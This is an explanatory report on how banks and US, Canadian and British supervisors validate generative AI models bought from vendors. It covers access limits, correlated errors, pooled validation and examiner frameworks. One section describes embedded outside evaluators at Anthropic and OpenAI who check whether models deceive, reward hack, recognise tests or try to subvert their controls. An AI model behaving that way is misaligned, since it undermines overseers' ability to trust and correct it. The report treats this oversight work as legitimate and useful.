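The bank validators who review the tool that drafts credit memos know how to read a company's accounts and which mistakes lead to bad loans, and they gain nothing from the vendor's sales. But they can't see the model's weights (its parameters), its training data or most of the vendor's internal test results, and few of them have trained a language model. Their independence is also limited, because they work for the same bank as the lending department, which wants to keep a tool that saves its analysts hours.

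The developer's staff can inspect the weights, compare the model with earlier versions and run experiments to find out why it produces made-up figures. But many of them own shares in the company, and a serious objection could delay a release that their colleagues have worked on for months. They may also know little about lending.

If management backs them, the bank's validators can refuse to approve the application, or get its prompt rewritten or its loan limit lowered. They have almost no influence over the vendor's model. If a bank spends $20 million a year with a vendor whose revenue is $40 billion, it accounts for 0.05% of the vendor's sales. The vendor may well fix a fault that affects thousands of customers, but it has little reason to retrain a model because one bank dislikes how the model treats leases. The bank can threaten to leave, but the threat is credible only if the bank has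 already tested another model.

The agencies let outside parties validate vendor products, as long as the bank oversees the work and makes it part of its own risk management. Hiring a consultant helps less than it seems to, because the consultant brings expertise but has the same access as the bank and can only send text to the model and read its replies.

A bank gets much better access if it chooses a model whose weights anyone can download. Its validators can then keep the version fixed, inspect the model's internal activity and repeat a test as often as they like. They will usually still lack the training data, and the model may be less capable than the best ones sold as a service. The developer's nationality can also raise questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have been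 asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology.

### What a vendor hands over

In the 2026 guidance, the agencies maintain that the principles of model risk management still apply even when a vendor withholds its code, data and methodology. They describe sound practice as understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. A bank can do this for a purchased credit score but not for a frontier model, which may be one reason to welcome the guidance's exclusion of generative AI.

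The OCC addressed the problem more directly in its November 2026 framework for examiners, suggesting that uses with higher consequences may need more independent validation. But according to Morrison Foerster, the framework also lets banks adjust how independent their reviews are when they rely on outside or continuously updated models. This is realistic, but it could weaken the review when the bank knows least about the model.

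The same three agencies had issued more practical advice in June 2023, in *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships: Risk Management*. It applies to all suppliers, so a bank can use it without deciding whether a chatbot is a model. It covers planning, initial checks on the supplier, the contract, monitoring and termination. The agencies suggested that contracts cover performance measures, the right to audit, notice of incidents, the use of subcontractors, and what happens if the service fails or the bank leaves. They also recognised that a bank with little bargaining power may not get the terms it wants. It should then decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and it may do better by joining other banks to negotiate.

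For the credit-memo tool, the validators' requests might turn out like this:

| What the validators want | What they can usually get | What they can do about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use of the model through the vendor's service | Test outputs, or choose a downloadable model |
| Training data | A general description and a cut-off date | Test on accounts published after that date |
| Internal test results | A system card, mostly about dangers to the public | Build a test set; ask for results on financial documents |
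| Known faults | Whatever the vendor publishes | Ask for a duty to notify customers |
| Notice of changes | Named versions and retirement dates | Rerun the tests before switching |
| Evidence of security | An outside auditor's report or certificate | Check that it covers the service the bank uses |

Vendors tend to be most forthcoming about the last row, because security audits have established standards. Such an audit can show that the vendor restricts who sees the bank's data, but it doesn't test whether the model mistakes a loss for a profit.

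The right to audit is hard to use when a vendor has many bank customers. If 500 banks each sent a team to the same vendor for two weeks a year, about 19 teams would be on site at any time. No vendor would accept that, and most of the teams would ask for the same documents. It makes more sense for one reviewer to examine the vendor and share the findings with everyone. Some AI developers have begun to allow this, although they did not design the arrangement for banks.

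### Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often got a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can cause harm while only the developer is using it. Much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending prompts to the finished model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

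In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have Anthropic equipment and a workspace in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that they can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions.

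OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

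Apollo Research describes its terms in more detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as does Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | People OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
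| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports; claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence | Own report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it; METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it; Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |

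Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it can ask for more and will report what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to its employees. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

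The London Whale case shows why talking to staff matters. JPMorgan's reviewers knew that staff ran the VaR model by hand in spreadsheets, but they never checked whether the office had automated the process, a step their action plan required. A junior employee who was still copying data between spreadsheets could have told them that it hadn't.

### What the reviewers found and what they could publish

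METR's first findings suggest that deep access is worth having. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. That is trivially different from two, but a reader of the public report could have concluded that the factor was well below two.

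METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would probably have left that out if it had only wanted to keep Anthropic happy.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

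Publication rights are a poor guide to how much the public learns, as a comparison with an earlier review shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the three METR researchers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. The later team had stronger rights but saw far more sensitive material, and it had to leave out most of the best evidence.

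Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

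The objection about authority seems the most serious. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, so a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the questions, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. The objection about independence is weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic. But friends can disagree over a threshold and still be lenient with each other when a finding would stop a release, and nothing published so far tests whether that would happen here.

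An evaluator's financial ties to the vendor are another concern. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs and the use of equipment and desks. Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator in September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. In its September announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an OpenAI assessor, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

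### Could a bank rely on these reviews?

Banks routinely rely on external audits when they lend to companies, instead of counting a borrower's inventory themselves. The auditor tests a defined claim, that the accounts give a fair picture of the company, against published accounting standards. The law requires the auditor to be independent, and people who lose money through a negligent audit can sometimes sue.

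Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even with perfect access, an auditor would have no equivalent of accounting rules to check the findings against.

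METR and Apollo Research look for models that deceive their developers or escape their control, so a clean report from either would not show a bank that the model can read a balance sheet. METR also did not publish its view of the mid-July models until November, by which time a bank might be using a newer one.

Some of the findings could still help a validator avoid a bad assumption. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and reward hacking. If the tests often miss these behaviors, a bank should give less weight to the reassuring parts of OpenAI's system cards. Apollo Research is studying whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion, which matters to a bank that monitors its payment agent by reading the agent's reasoning. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but this matters less to a bank than to the public,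 since a bank buys only released models.

So a bank could use such a review the way it uses a credit bureau's report, as one piece of evidence in a decision it still has to make itself. It should record which version of the model the reviewers examined and what they weren't allowed to see, and it should still run all of its own tests.

### Does independence work in banks?

Economists have found good evidence that banks understate their risk estimates when they profit from it. In a 2016 working paper, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied individual loans in Germany after banks there began using their own models to set capital requirements. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on comparable loans outside the new system, so the people who set the rates seem to have known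 about the extra risk.

Several banks often share one large loan, and each makes its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same borrowers. Across a portfolio the difference was as much as one percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found a similar pattern in trading. In the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often.

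These studies show that incentives bias models, which is the reason to want independent reviewers. But the banks studied already had validators and supervisors, and their models were still biased, so the studies aren't evidence that independent review removes the bias.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) addresses the question more directly. It measures the strength and independence of risk management at large US banking groups with an index based on factors such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay. Groups that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may be more likely both to pay their risk officers well and to avoid bad loans, so strong risk management may not have caused the difference. The result is consistent with the JPMorgan case, where the reviewers found the model's weaknesses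 but lacked the rank to delay it.

The best experiment on who should pay the reviewer comes from outside banking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

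The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the payment. It is also far easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. Still, the experiment is a good reason to take Anthropic at its word about pooled funding, and to worry about an evaluator that is also a large customer.

### When many banks use the same model

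Supervisors also have reason to care who reviews these models because many firms depend on the same few providers. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, examined the supply of generative AI in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report treated this dependence as a weakness of the financial system and found that authorities were at an early stage in monitoring it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a flaw common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. By October 2026, according to Anand and colleagues, banks' need to monitor their dependence on outside technology providers was part of the reason for closer scrutiny.

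A mistake shared by many banks is harder to notice than an outage, which every bank sees at once. For example, some companies get a bank to pay their suppliers early, then repay the bank later. They list what they owe the bank under ordinary unpaid bills. An experienced analyst may treat this as debt. If a popular model doesn't, its credit memos will understate these companies' debt. When only one bank makes this mistake, a company's other lenders limit its borrowing by charging more or refusing to lend. But if 30 banks rely on the same model, none of them refuses, so the company borrows too much and all 30 lose money when it fails.

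Using models from different vendors provides only limited independence, because the models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-choice question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models, which banks are most likely to buy, also tended to make the same errors across providers.

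The same study found that correlated errors distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a tool makes serious errors in 40 of 1,000 memos. A grader with unrelated weaknesses might catch 32 of them and miss 8. A grader from the same vendor might catch only 16 and miss 24, so its report would show half as many errors. A bank should therefore choose a grader from another vendor.

### Pooled or certified validation

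If 40 banks use the same model for credit memos, each may spend ten weeks of a validator's time testing every new version, for a total of 400 weeks per version. If they jointly paid for 100 weeks of shared testing and each spent four weeks testing its own application, the total would fall to 260. The shared testing could also be more thorough, because it would get ten times as much validator time as one bank spends now. A vendor might also give a group of 40 large customers documents and answers that it would refuse to give a single bank.

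One reviewer has already worked with several AI developers at once. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Banks would want different tests, but the pilot suggests that competitors will give the same outside reviewer access if each can protect its secrets.

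The main objection to a shared certificate is that the risk depends on how each bank uses the model. Suppose a model misreads 1% of borrowers' accounts in dollars and 10% of those in other currencies. If 95% of the shared test set is in dollars, the certificate will show an error rate of about 1.5%. A bank with half its borrowers reporting in other currencies should expect 5.5%. The certifier could fix this problem by publishing the two rates separately, so that each bank can weight them by its mix of customers. But no certifier can account for a bank's prompt, its document search or how carefully its analysts read the drafts.

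A certificate could also make banks lazy. Before 2008, companies that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and many investors relied on those ratings instead of looking at the loans. The arithmetic of discovery gives another reason to keep banks testing. If 30 banks test a model independently and each has a 10% chance of finding the supplier-finance error, the chance that at least one finds it is

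1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If all 30 banks rely on one certifier that runs the same kind of test as a single bank, the chance falls to 10%. A certifier with a much larger budget could make up the difference, but only by running many different tests instead of repeating one standard test.

At present, the bank that finds the error has little reason to tell the other 29, and may see the discovery as an advantage. A shared register of faults, listing the model version and a test that reproduces each fault, would be worth having even if banks never agree on a certificate. It would cost little and leave each bank responsible for its own use of the model. The vendor would also see the faults, and would find them harder to ignore if all 30 banks complained.

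## How supervisors now treat generative AI in banks

Supervisors are better placed than any single bank to notice a fault that 30 banks share, because they examine all 30. But in April 2026 the US agencies left generative AI out of their model risk guidance, and the OCC's examiners had no written guide to the technology for the next six and a half months. State supervisors published one in September, and the OCC published its own in November.

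### The promised request for information

In its April announcement, the OCC wrote that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information is a published list of questions that anyone can answer. Agencies often issue one before they write guidance, and it places no duties on banks. In May, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described the request as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

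In March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT was released, these three agencies and two other federal agencies had already asked how financial institutions use AI, how they control it and what makes it hard to adopt (regreport.info, *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention*, 2021). More than five years later, the OCC described its November document as the first guidance on how examiners should look into banks' AI (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). Going by that record, a new request is unlikely to produce guidance quickly.

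A new request from the agencies would be most useful if it asked for the error rates that banks leave out of their announcements. The agencies could ask each bank how many generative AI applications it runs, how many it has tested on real inputs, and what error rate it found for each model version. If 12 of 30 banks reported more errors in credit memos after the same vendor update, the agencies would have good evidence of a shared fault, which a bank looking only at its own results might have blamed on its prompt.

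### Questions in routine examinations

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for a guide. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report from June, says regulators had begun raising the subject during routine bank examinations. Schroeder adds that US regulators have asked how banks use, limit and monitor advanced models. By October, US and European regulators were looking at AI agents, security safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions, according to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

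These are sensible questions, but they are mostly about control. A bank could answer all of them for its payment tool by explaining that the tool files invoices, can't pay more than $50,000 at a time and has someone watching it. It could do so without knowing that one payment in 200 is wrong. An examiner could quickly find out whether the bank has any test results by also asking for the latest ones.

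OCC examiners also had less written material to work from. Along with the 2011 guidance, the OCC had withdrawn its 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and the "Model Risk Management" booklet in its handbook for examiners.

Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that in a July speech the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Bowman, favoured lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. This approach fits the materiality test in the 2026 guidance, but it depends on the bank noticing when staff use a low-risk tool for something riskier.

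### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin that announced the framework on November 4, has a misleading title. The framework uses "super intelligence" for whatever US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites an executive order from September 2026. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The OCC's definition includes decision trees that estimate the chance of default, although the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance still covers other kinds. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

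The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The questions in the last column below are illustrations and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can it do anything except turn approved invoices into payments? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | How much of a wrong payment can the bank recover? |
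| Control | Human approval or supervision; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops it from editing the supplier list? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who answers for its errors, and who sees the monthly count? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience | Who files 4,000 invoices a month if the bank switches it off? |
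| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Has anyone outside payment operations repeated the tests? |

The OCC also places human supervision under oversight and cybersecurity under resilience.

Much of the first pillar resembles a good inventory entry. Morrison Foerster says a bank may record what a system is and isn't designed to do, which data it can access, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The record may also state "who or what" can invoke the system, which there was no reason to include in the 2011 guidance. If another department's AI purchasing agent starts sending requests to the payment tool, the tool has a new user that nobody approved, even though its code and prompt haven't changed.

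For the second pillar, the OCC suggests factors such as reversibility, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and the breadth of the system's permissions. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. In April the agencies had left fixed rule-based software out of the definition of a model, so a bank could have skipped model validation for that agent. The OCC has improved on this by treating the ability to move money as a source of risk, whatever kind of software has it.

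The component on model risk management is weaker. According to Morrison Foerster, some of the principles "may be instructive", but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. Reasons to adapt it include the consequences of an error, how quickly a tool changes, its reliance on outside or continuously updated models, and non-determinism, meaning the same input can produce different outputs.

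Adapting validation could mean doing more of it or less. Suppose a vendor releases a new version of the model behind the credit-memo tool every three months, and a full validation takes eight weeks. Validating every release fully would take 32 weeks a year. One bank does one full validation a year and spends a week rerunning its test set after each of the other three releases, for a total of 11 weeks. Another decides not to validate a model that will be replaced in three months. The first bank's approach is much better, though both have adapted the frequency of validation to the rate of change. Similarly, non-determinism is a good reason to run every test several times, but a bank could also use it as an excuse to run no exact tests at all.

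An examiner can still distinguish the two banks, because the OCC suggests that uses with greater consequences may need stronger controls and more independent validation. But most of the framework is worded with "may", and Morrison Foerster points out that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks and no enforceable standards. Schroeder writes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding. He is probably right about the large banks, which have staff who prepare for examinations and can now read many of the questions in advance.

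The framework does much less to address faults in a shared model. The OCC writes that the framework does not imply "any requirement to aggregate" the risk from AI. It does list dependencies between systems as a factor in ranking them, and it suggests that internal reports may cover concentrations. But a bank with 300 applications on one vendor's model could rank each one carefully without estimating what would happen if they all failed in the same week.

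A model inventory can't deal with outside agents that reach a bank through its own channels, but the OCC suggests, under operational resilience, that banks' plans may cover them. These include the personal AI agents that banks found in customers' accounts in October. A bank can't validate them, but it can practise slowing or blocking them without locking out customers.

### The state supervisors' guide

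The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, a group of state bank regulators, released its own AI framework on September 16. Targeted News Service, which carried the announcement, describes it as a resource for state examiners who assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework gives examiners risk tiers, questions to ask and documents to request. It also covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

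Pape notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. That figure overstates the guide's reach, since most of these banks are small, and the OCC supervises the main banks of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, which have national charters. But some heavy users of AI have state charters. BNY, which uses "digital employees", has long run its main bank under a New York charter, so the OCC's framework doesn't apply to it.

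A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and neither joined the OCC's framework. A state examiner might therefore ask the bank detailed questions about its language models, and a federal examiner might ask more general ones a few months later. If the state examiner asks for the test results on the credit-memo tool, it would help the federal examiner to ask for them too.

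The guide also covers companies that the federal guidance never did, including the non-bank lenders the Consumer Bankers Association had complained about. A state-licensed mortgage lender that uses a language model to read payslips may now have to explain how often the model misreads them. How often lenders must do this will depend on each state, because the conference can offer its members a guide but does not examine companies itself.

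### Canada, Britain and Singapore

Canada kept AI inside its rules for models. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and requires only that the model process data to generate "results". A summary of a phone call is a result, so a Canadian bank doesn't have to argue about whether text counts as a quantitative estimate.

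Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. The statement has no separate regime for generative AI, but its definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so it can cover language models.

| | United States | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 2026 guidance | Guideline E-23 | SS1/23 |
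| Start date | April 2026 | May 2027 | May 2024 |
| Institutions | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Federally regulated financial institutions | Firms that may use their own models to compute capital |
| A model's output | Quantitative estimates | Results | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Generative AI | Out of scope | In scope as an AI method | In scope if it meets the definition |

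The British statement also differs from the American guidance on simple calculations. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks firms to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that matter to their decisions, even when these are not models. It also wants a senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk management. Such a manager would have given JPMorgan's reviewers someone to go to in 2012 when the Chief Investment Office failed to automate its spreadsheets.

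Singapore's financial regulator proposed separate guidelines for AI in November 2025, covering generative AI and agents. This approach avoids the argument about definitions, but it makes it easier for a bank to end up with one list of AI uses and another of models.

A bank that uses the same call summariser in New York, Toronto and London will have to treat it as a model in Toronto from May 2027, and probably already has to in London if its British business falls under SS1/23. The American guidance does not call for this. A large bank may find it cheaper to apply one standard everywhere, in which case the Canadian and British rules would influence how it treats the summariser in New York.

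It is harder to say whether the foreign approach works better. Putting a summariser in scope gives a validator the authority to examine it but doesn't define a good summary. The Canadian guideline isn't in effect yet, so it has no results to judge. Few firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey understood their third-party AI in depth. This suggests that wider definitions won't fix the problem of access to vendors, though it isn't evidence that SS1/23 has failed, because many of the firms surveyed are probably outside its scope.

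### Are the examiners' existing powers enough?

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have many of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely. He acknowledges that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI.

The OCC tells examiners to treat AI as something that can add to existing risks, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than as a separate category. If a payment tool loses $60,000 a month, for example, the bank has an operational loss, and an examiner can investigate it without a theory of how language models work. The 2023 guidance on suppliers still applies to AI vendors. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets federal agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks. It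 is less clear whether selling access to a general-purpose model counts as such a service. If it does, supervisors could see evidence that no bank can get for itself.

Supervision is weakest in what an examiner can do after finding a problem. A bank won't be criticised just for departing from the April guidance, and other recent policies have also raised the threshold for criticism, as Law360 reported. For example, a call summariser that often leaves out customers' complaints may lose the bank almost no money. An examiner would then have to show a breach of consumer law or an unsafe practice, and a few dozen bad summaries may not be enough. Harker's argument is therefore stronger for tools that move money than for tools that inform staff.

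### What the exclusion leaves banks to work out

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 guidance was a poor fit for language models and had slowed their use. It objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its AI and who challenges the results, but the bank has to guess what counts as a good answer.

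The article's best example is a chain of agents, each working on the previous one's output. Under the 2011 guidance, every model had an owner and a validator. If five agents each handle 99% of cases correctly, their errors are independent and nobody corrects a mistake along the way, the chain gets about 95% of cases right. Five separate validation reports would each show a 1% error rate and miss the roughly 5% error rate that reaches the customer. The OCC's framework now mentions interdependencies but leaves it to the bank to test the whole chain.

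Another concern is who pays when a vendor's model fails. According to the article, vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank pays its vendor $20 million a year and a fault in the model costs the bank $100 million, the bank bears at least $80 million of the loss. Insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026, according to the article. The exclusion probably matters less than it sounds, because these policies mainly cover injury and property damage and wouldn't normally pay for bad loans or misdirected payments even without it.

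The article ends by asking whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each of its agents. The OCC now suggests that banks identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, so national banks at least know they may be asked. BNY already assigns a human manager to each digital employee. Smaller banks still have much the same gap that the article describes.

### How quickly would rules go out of date?

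The American Banker article on regulatory silence is more favourable to the exclusion. It argues that AI changes too fast for any fixed framework, that existing duties still apply, and that validating these tools before deployment is "nearly impossible" because their behaviour changes afterwards.

The last claim is too strong. A vendor's model doesn't usually change by itself, and a bank that has a named version can test it before use and test again before switching to another.

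The article is more persuasive about existing duties. In its example, auditors follow data from a generative AI tool into a bank's credit models and then into its reserves for expected loan losses. Suppose a bank has $2 billion of car loans and sets aside $40 million because it expects to lose 2% of them. If a language model misreads payslips in a way that lowers the loss estimate by a tenth, the reserve will be $4 million too small. An auditor has reason to care about that whether or not the payslip reader counts as a model. However, this argument only covers errors that end up in the accounts.

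The 2011 guidance called for banks to keep an inventory of their models and to give reviewers enough standing to stop a model, and both requests make as much sense now as they did then. A more specific rule, such as one requiring banks to explain their models with SHAP, would have been of little use for language models. The vocabulary has changed faster than these requests. The OCC wrote about AI in April and about super intelligence by November, but it was still asking what a system is for and who checks it. It plans to update the framework regularly, which is a reasonable way to handle the parts that change.

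### What Congress could add

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to pass legislation. By contrast, federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

Neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework requires a bank to test a language model, so the attorneys general are right that there is a gap. But the agencies may not need Congress to fill it at banks. They can already write binding rules on safe and sound banking, and have chosen not to do so for generative AI. Later regulators could decide otherwise, and that decision could also be reversed. A law would be harder to undo, which is an advantage if it is well written but a serious drawback if it fixes a definition of "agent" that no longer makes sense three years later.

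The case for legislation is stronger for AI vendors, which bank supervisors can oversee only indirectly. Congress could settle whether supervisors may examine companies that supply general-purpose models to banks. It could also require these companies to tell customers about serious faults, since most banks are too small as customers to insist on this themselves.
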